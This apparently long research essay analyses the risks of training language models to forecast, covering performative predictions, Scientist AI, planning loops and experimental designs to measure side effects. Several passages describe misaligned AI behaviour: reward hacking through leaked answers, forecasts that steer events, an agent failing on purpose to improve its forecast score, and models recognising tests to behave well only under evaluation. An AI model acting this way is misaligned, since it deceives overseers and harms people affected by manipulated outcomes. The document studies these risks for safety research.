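The experiment by Qi and colleagues is closer to forecasting training, which also rewards a model for answering every question. Chandak and colleagues changed their reward so that their model would guess instead of answering "Unknown". A model that learns to always give a number might also do so for questions it should decline, such as which of two attacks would kill more people. But reinforcement learning makes some of the model's own answers more likely instead of teaching it to copy someone else's, so it may disturb other habits less.

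Forecasting training could resemble the programming case if answers leak. A model that earns rewards by finding the outcome in an article, or by exploiting flaws in an automated grader, is learning to cheat. Developers already have a reason to remove leaks, because leaks harm accuracy, and the Anthropic result suggests that they might also harm the model's conduct.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

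LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict his team's World Cup results. He can predict accurately by forecasting a defeat and then playing badly on purpose. A forecaster that only publishes probabilities has less power than a player, but it can still influence an event if enough people act on its forecasts. Researchers call such forecasts performative predictions.

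The theory of scoring rules mostly leaves out the possibility that a forecaster can influence the event being forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper in which McCarthy explicitly assumes that the forecaster cannot do this. Without that assumption, a proper scoring rule can reward a false forecast.

Suppose a widely read AI system publishes a probability f that a certain manufacturer will go bankrupt. Lenders react to the forecast, so the true probability becomes

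p = 0.1 + 0.8f.

Only a forecast of 50% is self-consistent, meaning that it equals the probability it brings about. The expected Brier score is still (f − p)² + p(1 − p), but p now depends on f. Substituting for p gives

expected Brier score = 0.1 + 0.6f(1 − f).

This is highest, and therefore worst, at exactly 50%.

| Published forecast | Resulting probability | Error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
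| 0% | 10% | 10 points | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 5 points | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | none | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 5 points | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 10 points | 0.10 |

If the system forecasts a 100% chance of bankruptcy, it scores 0.10, even though the forecast raises the manufacturer's risk to 90% and is still wrong by 10 percentage points. A forecast of 0% would score just as well and would probably save the manufacturer. The system has an incentive to make the outcome nearly certain, in either direction, because nearly certain events are easier to forecast.

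Weaker influence can still distort forecasts, though not by much. If the true probability is p = 0.24 + 0.2f, where f is the forecast, the self-consistent forecast is 30%. The best-scoring forecast is about 23%, which lowers the true probability to about 29%. The expected score improves only from 0.210 to 0.207, so a training program would need a great many such questions to detect the difference amid the noise in real outcomes.

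When a forecast can influence the outcome, the forecast that scores best is usually inaccurate. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0% and 100% almost never equals the probability it brings about. In computer simulations of questions with two or five possible answers, they often found errors of more than 5–10%. They chose how strongly the forecasts influenced the outcomes, so the simulations don't show how much influence real forecasts have.

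Their example of a bank run shows that even honest forecasts can do harm. A newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one that leaves depositors safe. The best expected score, 0.054, comes from forecasting a run with certainty, which makes a run about 95% likely.

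A forecaster can also get a worse score for giving a useful warning. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a terrorist attack, and the government will act on any forecast of 60% or more, cutting the chance to 10%. A published forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.45 (lower is better), because the government will probably prevent the attack. A forecast of 59% has an expected score of 0.22, but the government does nothing and the attack remains 70% likely. Under Abaluck's proposal to regulate AI companies by forecast, rewarding evaluators for live accuracy could therefore teach them to keep their forecasts just below the threshold for a pause.

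### When training rewards influence

Training a model on past events, as most published projects do, does not create these incentives. A forecast made today cannot change the result of last year's election. In the bankruptcy example, p would be fixed and the best forecast would be f = p. A model trained this way might still influence people after release, but the training would never have rewarded it for doing so.

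Training on live questions doesn't automatically give a model an incentive to influence the outcomes. *FutureWorld* trains a model on the outcomes of open questions it has forecast, but if nobody outside the project acts on a forecast, the forecast has no influence for training to reward. The danger arises when a company publishes its model's forecasts, or trades on them, and then trains the model on the outcomes.

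Even then, GRPO, the usual training algorithm, weakens the incentive because it compares several answers to the same question against a single real outcome. Suppose the model gives two answers about the manufacturer, 50% and 100%, and the company publishes one at random.

| Published answer | Chance of bankruptcy | Expected score of the 50% answer | Expected score of the 100% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
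| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.30 |

A lower score is better, so training favours the honest answer. The 100% answer scores well when the company publishes it, but badly when the company publishes the honest answer instead. This protection comes from a feature of the algorithm that its designers didn't intend as a safeguard, and nobody seems to have relied on it in practice.

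A company can easily restore the incentive by comparing whole versions of a model on their live records. A version that always forecasts 100% in cases like the manufacturer's will average 0.10, while a version that gives self-consistent forecasts will average 0.25. The company will probably release the first version more widely. Customers who choose between forecasting services by their track records would make the same mistake. This selection could favour forecasts that influence events even if no model had learned to influence anyone on purpose.

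Most forecasts have little influence on the events they predict. A hurricane forecast, for example, doesn't change the hurricane. Financial panics, elections, coups and arms races are more worrying because they depend on what people expect others to do. Forecasts would also have more influence if many people relied on the same few models.

### Ways to remove the incentive

One remedy is a different scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to self-consistency if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But such a rule penalizes errors at some probabilities vastly more than at others, so a model trained with it might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. For questions with three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule gives the same guarantee. *Scoring Rules for Performative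 Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a simple model of yes-or-no forecasting and constructs rules that discourage manipulation in that model.

Another approach is to update the model as if the published forecast had already fixed the event's probability. In the bankruptcy example, a published forecast of 80% makes the true probability 74%, so the next version learns to forecast 74%. Publishing that forecast makes the true probability 69%, and so on until the forecasts settle at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind lead to honest forecasts without rewarding the model for choosing a particular outcome.

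However, the first forecast can determine the outcome. Repeated updates bring a first forecast of a 55% chance of a bank run down to 10%, but take one of 65% up to 90%. A forecaster could honestly publish either result, but the bank probably fails if the forecast is 90%. Removing a bad incentive therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and somebody may still need to choose which self-consistent forecast to publish.

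A developer could also reward only forecasts that nobody sees, for example by withholding a random 5% of live forecasts and training the model only on those. Oesterheld and colleagues credit earlier researchers with the idea of asking an AI about a world its answer cannot influence. Training only on withheld forecasts removes the model's incentive to influence events through its forecasts, but it also teaches the model to forecast what would happen if nobody read them. A government needs to know that when it is warned of an attack, but it is less useful to a bank's depositors, who will all read the forecast.

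*Conditional Forecasts* proposes asking for conditional probabilities instead. In the bank example, a forecaster could give the chance of a run if the central bank lends money and the chance if it doesn't. Once the central bank announces its choice, the forecast may have little further effect on depositors. But the forecaster may still gain by steering the central bank towards whichever choice makes the result easier to predict. Also, only the forecast for the option the central bank chooses can be scored.

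All of these remedies have drawbacks, but training on past events has few for a developer beyond the loss of fresh questions, so it seems the sensible default for any system whose forecasts many people will read. Developers who want to train on live questions could keep the forecasts private until the questions resolve.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a powerful predictor with no goals, which he and his colleagues call Scientist AI. Their paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), argues that an AI is a dangerous agent only if it combines intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals and few means to act. The paper concedes that agentic behaviour could still arise in subtle ways.

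The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and gives the probability that it is true. LawZero, the non-profit organisation Bengio founded to build the system, describes two main ways the Predictor's training differs from a chatbot's.

A chatbot learns to continue human writing, so it may also learn to imitate people's deceit or wish to survive. The Predictor's training data would instead record most writing as a fact about who wrote what. A politician's claim that a dam is safe would become "the politician said that the dam is safe". The Predictor would have to use measurements and other evidence to work out whether the dam is safe.

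Under a rule called consequence-invariance, the training would also never reward the Predictor for what happens after somebody uses a prediction. The developers fix the dataset in advance and score the Predictor only against it. They also can't use live results to choose between versions, which rules out the mistake in the bankruptcy example. If several forecasts about a bank are self-consistent, a separate program chooses between them by explicit criteria. People can inspect these criteria, but whoever writes them has considerable power over the bank.

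The separate program would also block dangerous answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, then a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm. The program compares that second estimate with the risk of not answering and withholds the answer. Unlike a ban on whole topics, this check could in principle allow a harmless question about a toxin. But it depends on good forecasts of rare harms, which are hard to verify.

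The latest result is a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider harms that would require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly telling the safety check that harmful actions are safe. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

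R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some Predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

These numbers are only illustrations, because the paper proves the bound but doesn't estimate R or C for a trained system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because coordinated errors are rare by chance, and that C is small because training never rewards harmful consequences. The argument depends mostly on the second claim, because if C were a million instead of 100, the bound would allow a dangerous Predictor every time. A sceptic could dispute that claim, since a system with goals might also be very good at prediction, and training could then favour it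 without rewarding its goals.

The bound also doesn't cover the risks from errors caused by too little data, people who misuse accurate predictions, or agents built around the Predictor. The paper specifies what the program that rewrites the training data must do, but doesn't give a finished method for doing it. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero's immediate aim is an add-on that guards existing models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

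The argument for Scientist AI only partly supports forecasting training as developers now practise it. Training on past events follows the rule against rewarding consequences, so it may add no new motive to influence events. But the projects of Turtel, Chandak and Mantic all started with language models that had already learned to imitate human writing. Any unwanted goals from that earlier training, including a motive to influence events, could survive training on 10,000 or even 100,000 forecasting questions.

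### From predictions to plans

A short program can turn a predictor into a planner. It lists possible actions, has the predictor estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, and picks the one with the highest chance. Suppose a company wants to block a new law. The predictor gives a petition a 5% chance of success, a lawsuit 20%, and an appeal to the committee's chair 35%. The program picks the appeal, then uses the predictor to find the argument most likely to persuade her. The whole system pursues the company's goal even though the predictor has no goal of its own.

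This is a serious objection to treating prediction as safe in itself. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could use the Predictor inside an agent, and they claim only that the Predictor would not add hidden goals. They propose putting any goals in a separate program that people can inspect and having the Predictor check each action for harm. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch, where the Predictor would forecast the consequences before anyone allowed the agent to go ahead. This check protects a developer who wants to use it, but someone planning harm could leave it out.

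How well the loop works depends on whether the predictor can distinguish causation from correlation. Companies may sue mainly when they are already losing, so a model trained on ordinary news questions could underestimate how much suing helps. The forecasting projects described earlier did not train on causal questions, which makes their models less useful for planning. Bengio and colleagues design their Predictor to estimate the effects of actions, because a safety check requires those estimates. If the design succeeds, the Predictor will be better suited to planning than today's trained forecasters.

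Searching for the best plan also tends to select one whose chance of success the predictor has overestimated. If 100 plans each have a 20% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the top-rated plan will on average appear to have about a 45% chance, though its real chance is still 20%. A predictor can be well calibrated on ordinary questions and still overrate the plan it ranks highest. Training that corrected this error would make plans more reliable, for good or bad purposes.

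Strategic planning is therefore an adjacent capability, though forecasting is only one part of it. A strategist must also think of options, carry them out and adapt when rivals respond. Payne's simulated crises suggest that a model can be good at one of these parts without being equally good at the others, since a small difference in forecasting accuracy couldn't explain why Claude won so often and GPT-5.2 so rarely. Still, modest gains can compound over a long plan. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of success, the whole plan has a 33% chance. If better choices raise each step to 90%, the plan's chance rises to 59%.

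Lukas Finnveden of Forethought wants developers to improve models' strategic analysis along with their forecasting, because it could help people avoid disastrous mistakes. But a model with unwanted goals could use the same skill to pursue those goals. The value of better strategic analysis therefore depends on how the model behaves as well as on who uses it, and training a model to forecast does not ensure that it behaves well.

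Lee and colleagues propose two ways to build forecasting into general AI agents. An agent could consult a separate forecasting model, for example to estimate how competitors would respond to a new product. Or developers could train a single model on both forecasting and its other tasks, so that reasoning about probabilities becomes part of everything it does. Lee and colleagues also suggest having models generate trees of possible events, so that users can see which actions lead to better outcomes.

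Keeping the forecaster separate from the agent that uses it seems safer than training one model to do both jobs. A developer can record every question the agent asks the forecaster, refuse some of them, and train the forecaster only on past events. In a single model, forecasting and acting share the same weights, and the training may reward both at once.

Rewarding an agent for both task success and forecast accuracy can create a version of the footballer's problem. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for completing a task, minus w times the Brier score of its own forecast that it will succeed. If it has a 60% chance of success, forecasts 60% and tries to succeed, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.24w. If it forecasts failure with certainty and then fails on purpose, its reward is 0. Failing on purpose therefore earns more whenever w is above 2.5. For a task with a 10% chance of success, the threshold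 is about 1.1.

If w is at or below 1, honest effort has the higher expected reward, whatever the chance of success. A developer can therefore remove this incentive by keeping the weight on forecasts that low. The developer would also have to check for less obvious versions of it, such as an incentive for an agent to choose dull but predictable methods because they are easier to forecast.

### Anticipating tests

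Better prediction could also make a model's conduct harder to judge, because a model that can accurately estimate the probability that it is being tested can behave differently in tests and in real use. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some language models can already tell when researchers are evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

LawZero researchers found indirect evidence that models might also recognise training. They disturbed the internal calculations of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models read a text. The models could often identify the affected sentence and, in some conditions, which of two kinds of disturbance had been used. Because one kind resembles a technique that developers use in training, the researchers discuss whether a model could learn to notice when it is being trained. The experiment did not show models using such knowledge to change their behaviour.

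A model can mislead testers even if it doesn't recognise every test. Suppose it behaves badly in 10% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. If it behaves as usual in the remaining tests, the testers see bad behaviour only 1% of the time and could easily conclude that the model is ten times safer than it is.

Forecasting training may not improve this kind of recognition much. News questions don't require a model to predict what its developers will do, and transfer was weak even between two formats of news question. Abaluck's evaluators would be a greater concern, because they would study AI companies' plans, test results and release decisions. A model trained on those subjects could learn how developers test other models, and so how they would probably test it.

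## Experiments that would support or refute the claim

Researchers could settle much of the disagreement about side effects by training copies of one model on different subjects and giving every copy the same safety tests. Published studies already cover parts of this experiment. Studying harmful use requires trials with people, because tests of a model alone can't show what anyone would achieve with its forecasts.

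### The matched comparison

All the copies start from the same model and get the same amount of computing.

| Copy | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Questions with their real outcomes | Measures the side effects |
| Coding, mathematics and science (one copy each) | Problems with checkable answers | Shows whether other training has larger side effects |
| Shuffled forecasting | The same questions, with outcomes swapped at random | Shows what training does when the outcomes teach nothing |
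| Forecasting without research | No questions about the results of experiments | Shows whether such questions teach skills useful for AI or weapons research |
| Forecasting without people | No questions about how people respond to events | Shows whether such questions teach persuasion |

The claim of relative safety also covers agentic ability, so the coding copy should practise long tasks with tools as well as short programs.

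The shuffled copy matters because training can improve a model even when the rewards contain no information. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards, using prompts that kept the instruction to solve a maths problem but replaced the problem with random text. In the best of 32 runs, the model's score on real maths problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, the score never exceeded 23%. They think the training brought out ability the model already had. Most runs gain much less than the best one, but without a shuffled copy, researchers could mistake such a gain for an effect of learning to forecast.

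A copy trained on shuffled outcomes can still learn to answer every question with the overall frequency of Yes. That could improve an overconfident model's Brier score while removing all its discrimination, meaning its ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Researchers therefore need to report calibration and discrimination separately for the untrained, shuffled and forecasting copies.

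Experimenters should also repeat training on shuffled outcomes with different shuffles, because the result can depend on the random draw. Levy trained a model twice on randomly drawn outcomes, changing only the draws. One run ended up closer to a model trained on the true answers, and the other to a model rewarded only for its answer format.

Leaving out some kinds of questions might reduce the risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Prophet Arena* reports that simple filters on pretraining data, the text a model first learns from, reduce hazardous capabilities. Filtering forecasting questions would probably do less, since the starting model has already read about biology and psychology. Also, too few news questions may be about experiments for removing them to matter. In Chandak and colleagues' training set, about 45% of answers are people's names and 20% are places.

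A more sensitive test would add a copy trained on a set in which a third of the questions are about research results. If hazard scores rise with the share of such questions, those questions are probably the source of the risk. Every copy should be trained on the same number of questions, with questions on other topics replacing any that are removed. The copy trained without questions about people would be useful only for this experiment.

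The result could depend on the starting model. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a raw Qwen3 model on each of four subjects, and training on any of them raised its score on a maths test by about 20 points. Results from a raw model might therefore not apply to the leading models of 2026, which have already had reasoning training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that identical maths training moved Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in opposite directions on many other tasks, so researchers should repeat the whole comparison with models from several developers.

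### What to test

Each copy of the model needs tests of general ability, dangerous knowledge, practical skills such as hacking and choosing experiments, persuasion, planning, deception and refusals. AI companies already run many of these. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates three models as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. Such ratings can't isolate the effect of one kind of training, because the finished products have had many kinds. But a company could run the same tests on a model with and without an added stage of forecasting training.

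Researchers should measure dangerous knowledge on versions of each copy that don't refuse, so that a change in refusals doesn't look like new knowledge.

Answer formats can also distort test results. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), coding training improved a chat model on most other tasks but lowered a raw model's scores, partly because the raw model's answers became inconsistent in format and the scoring program couldn't extract them. A hazard test made up of easy questions could also exaggerate how much training would help with a difficult attack. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on one subject improved easy tests in others but barely affected hard ones.

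Written questions would also miss changes in how a model goes about a task. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained a Kimi model on 1,700 coding tasks and tested it on six outside benchmarks. The paper attributes the gains to the model learning "a way of finishing work", not new knowledge of the subject. That habit would also help with a long harmful task, so the planning tests should have the copies carry out long tasks.

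*FutureWorld* similarly concludes that training models to forecast made them better at gathering information and reasoning in general. After eight days of training on yes-or-no questions, its models made better forecasts in most subjects and on other types of question, but these tests all involved forecasting. Asking the same models to find obscure facts about the past would test the claim more directly.

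In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) provide a partial model for the experiment on refusals. They gave harmful prompts to Qwen2.5 models before and after training on maths or code. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 25 percentage points after training by imitation. This is encouraging because developers mostly use reinforcement learning to train models to forecast.

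But the average combines models that became safer with models that became less safe. On the largest set of 1,000 prompts, a 32B model gave harmful answers 9.9% of the time before maths training and 15.7% afterwards, while a 7B maths model went from 62.6% to 38.0% after one kind of reinforcement learning. The average can therefore improve because models that seldom refused became safer, even if a model that refused reliably became less safe. Companies are more likely to release a model that refuses reliably. Cho and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, training leaves safety unchanged if success at the task is statistically independent of whether the answer is harmful. This independence is plausible for school arithmetic but less certain for forecasts of wars and terrorist attacks.

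### Safer per what?

Even a perfect experiment could give opposite answers, depending on how researchers compare the results. Here is an example with invented figures.

| | Forecasting training | Coding training |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in hazard score | 1 point | 3 points |
| Rise in general ability | 1 point | 6 points |
| Hazard per training run | 1 | 3 |
| Hazard per point of general ability | 1.0 | 0.5 |

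Forecasting is safer per training run, but it adds twice as much hazard for each point of general ability.

A laboratory or charitable funder with a fixed computing budget should compare hazard per training run, which is also the comparison in the original claim.

Hazard per point of general ability matters to a regulator that limits models by their general capability. If the limit allows a 6-point rise in general ability and hazard grows in proportion, developers who reach the limit through forecasting training add 6 points of hazard, compared with 3 for coding training. A high ratio can also be evidence that training teaches a specific dangerous skill, since hazard rises more than expected from the gain in general ability.

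A government deciding what to subsidise should compare hazard with public benefit. In the example, coding adds three times as much hazard as forecasting, so forecasting provides more benefit per unit of hazard if its benefits are worth more than a third as much as coding's.

Someone who has already decided to get better forecasts also needs to compare how much hazard each method adds for a given improvement in the Brier score. Forecasting training might improve the score by 0.02 and add 1 point of hazard, while switching to a stronger general model might give the same improvement and add 4 points. A correction formula that improves the score by 0.016 without changing the model could be better than either.

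A ratio becomes meaningless when its denominator is close to zero. If forecasting training raises general ability by 0.1 points, with a margin of error of 1 point, the hazard per point of general ability could be almost anything. Researchers should therefore publish the change in each score with its margin of error, so readers can make the comparison they need.

### How many questions and training runs

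Detecting small side effects takes large tests. If two copies each score about 50% and answer different questions, the number of independent questions each copy needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / Δ².

Here Δ is the true difference between the copies. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a difference of 2 points (Δ = 0.02), n is about 9,800. With 300 questions per copy, the chance of detecting that difference is about 8%, so finding no significant difference on a few hundred questions is very weak evidence that there is none.

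Giving both copies the same questions makes the comparison much more precise, because only questions that one copy gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If forecasting training makes a model newly right on 11% of questions and newly wrong on 9%, detecting the 2-point gain takes about 3,900 questions. If those shares are 6% and 4%, it takes about 2,000. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons in general because they increase precision without extra data or computing.

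Asking each question several times also makes smaller differences between models detectable, but the number of questions limits the gain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through an example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond. Taking ten answers per question from each model instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, even unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6. Related questions add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times what a simple calculation gave.

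Testing a model on more questions can't correct for the effect of chance on a single training run. Two copies of a model trained on the same data can differ because the program shuffled the data or sampled answers differently. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only this kind of randomness and found that results varied between runs by about twice the error bar researchers usually quote.

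According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), reliably detecting a 2-point difference would take about 99 training runs for each kind of training, and a 5-point difference would take 16, which implies a standard deviation between runs of about 5 points. More stable training would need far fewer runs. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model on school maths with several versions of the algorithm, using three runs of each. The standard deviation of the model's average score on other subjects ranged from 0.1 to 2.6 points. Detecting a 2-point difference takes nearly 30 runs of each kind if the standard deviation is 2.6 points, and about six if it is 1 point.

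Both sources of error count:

(standard error)² ≈ 2σ²/R + ω²/n.

σ is the standard deviation between training runs, R is the number of runs of each kind, n is the number of questions, and ω² is how much the effect of training varies from question to question. Take σ = 0.02, R = 16, ω² = 0.2 and n = 4,000. Each term is then 0.00005, so the standard error is 1 point and the experiment can reliably detect a difference of 2.8 points. Doubling the number of questions lowers the standard error only to 0.87 points, and no number of questions lowers it below 0.71.

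Sixteen runs of each of the design's seven copies would be expensive but feasible. If each run took about 1,000 H100 chip-hours, like the final run by Chandak and colleagues, the total would be 112,000 chip-hours, between five and six times what they used for their whole project. Researchers with less money could start with the forecasting, shuffled and coding copies.

To show that training has no important side effect, researchers should decide in advance how large a change would matter, say 2 points, then check whether the whole 95% confidence interval lies within that limit. Failing to find an effect is not enough. If the estimated rise is 0.5 points with a standard error of 1, the interval runs from about −1.5 to 2.5, so an important rise remains possible. With a standard error of 0.5, the interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.5, which rules out a change of 2 points.

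*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines such limits with two checks on the test itself. Researchers compare a model with itself, which should show no change, and include models with known changes, which the test should detect. A test of conduct could use a model deliberately trained on insecure code as one of the changed models.

A large set of tests will also produce false alarms. If training had no effect on any of 40 independent measures, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 87%. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across all the comparisons, including any that researchers don't report. But a strict correction makes real harms easier to miss, so researchers should name a few serious hazards in advance and give those tests the most questions.

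### Trials with people

A randomised trial could measure harmful use directly without asking anyone to do harm. Researchers would give all volunteers the same search tools and assign them to work with no AI, the untrained model, the forecasting copy or the coding copy. Comparing the forecasting copy with no AI would show what a complete forecasting system adds, and comparing it with the untrained model would show what the training adds. Only the comparison with the coding copy would test the claim of relative safety.

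| Harm | Harmless stand-in task | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons research | Choose 10 of 100 experiments on growing baker's yeast | Share of the chosen experiments that work |
| Manipulation | Choose messages supporting a harmless local proposal | Change in consenting readers' opinions |
| Exploiting other traders | Trade contracts in a closed market with play money | Profit at other players' expense |
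| Timing an attack | Choose when to raid a defended base in a strategy game | Share of raids that succeed |

The tasks need to be neither too easy nor too hard. If 5% of people succeed without help and 10% with it, a trial needs about 430 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If help raises success from 20% to 40%, about 80 per group are enough. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices, so few people succeeded that even a large benefit could have gone unnoticed. Some participants should be experienced scientists, traders or strategists, since they may be better able to act on a good forecast.

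In the raiding game, researchers could vary which side has the forecaster. Raids might, for example, succeed 40% of the time when neither side has it, 55% when only the attackers do, 30% when only the defenders do, and 42% when both do. Giving it to everyone would then nearly cancel the advantage it gives attackers, which would support wide access. If raids succeeded 55% of the time even when both sides had it, wide access would be much harder to justify.

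Stand-in tasks can't reproduce all the conditions of a real attack. An attacker might have months to prepare and secret data, which would make a forecaster more useful, but might also fear arrest or distrust the software. A large benefit across several different tasks would be a serious warning, but we could infer little from a small benefit on yeast experiments about how much a forecaster would help a state weapons programme.

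### Results that would count

The table below compares forecasting training with coding, and researchers would need to repeat the comparison for science. The copy trained to forecast must also forecast better than it did before training, on questions free of the leaks that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes.

| Route to harm | Would support the claim | Would weaken it | Would refute it for this route |
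|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | The forecasting copy clearly gains less on unrelated tests than the coding copy | It gains less only because its forecasts barely improved | It gains at least as much |
| A specific dangerous skill | Every serious hazard score rises less than in the coding copy | One rises more, but not when training leaves out certain questions | One or more rise clearly more, whichever questions training leaves out |
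| The model's conduct | Harmful answers and deception increase less than in the coding copy, or not at all | They increase more, but equally in the shuffled copy, so a different training method might fix the problem | They increase more, and only when the model learns from real outcomes |
| Harmful use | People do less harm in stand-in tasks with the forecasting copy than with the coding copy | They do more, but not if defenders have the forecaster too | They do more even against defenders who have it |

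Results for different routes could conflict. For example, forecasting training might raise a persuasion score by 3 points and leave a biological hazards score unchanged, while coding training raises the biological hazards score by 1 point and leaves persuasion unchanged. Forecasting is then worse if a point on each scale is equally bad, but coding is worse if a point of biological hazard is five times as bad as a point of persuasion. Researchers should decide how to weight the scores before seeing the results, or they could pick the weights that support their own view.

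Results might also change with scale. Chandak and colleagues expect broader improvements from larger training runs, so researchers should repeat the main comparison at, for example, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chip-hours. If the forecasting copy's hazard scores rise faster with compute than the coding copy's, forecasting training could be safer than coding training in small experiments but more dangerous at the scale a large company would use.

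Outside researchers could begin without training anything. Chandak and colleagues have released their trained 8B model, and Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, have released a Qwen3-32B model whose Brier score improved by 27% with forecasting training. The original Qwen3 models are also public, so anyone with suitable tests could compare hazards and refusals before and after forecasting training. A large rise in hazards in either model would be an early warning, though ruling out chance would take several more training runs. Small changes would be mildly reassuring, but testing the claim of relative safety would still require a copy of the model trained on coding with the same amount of computing.
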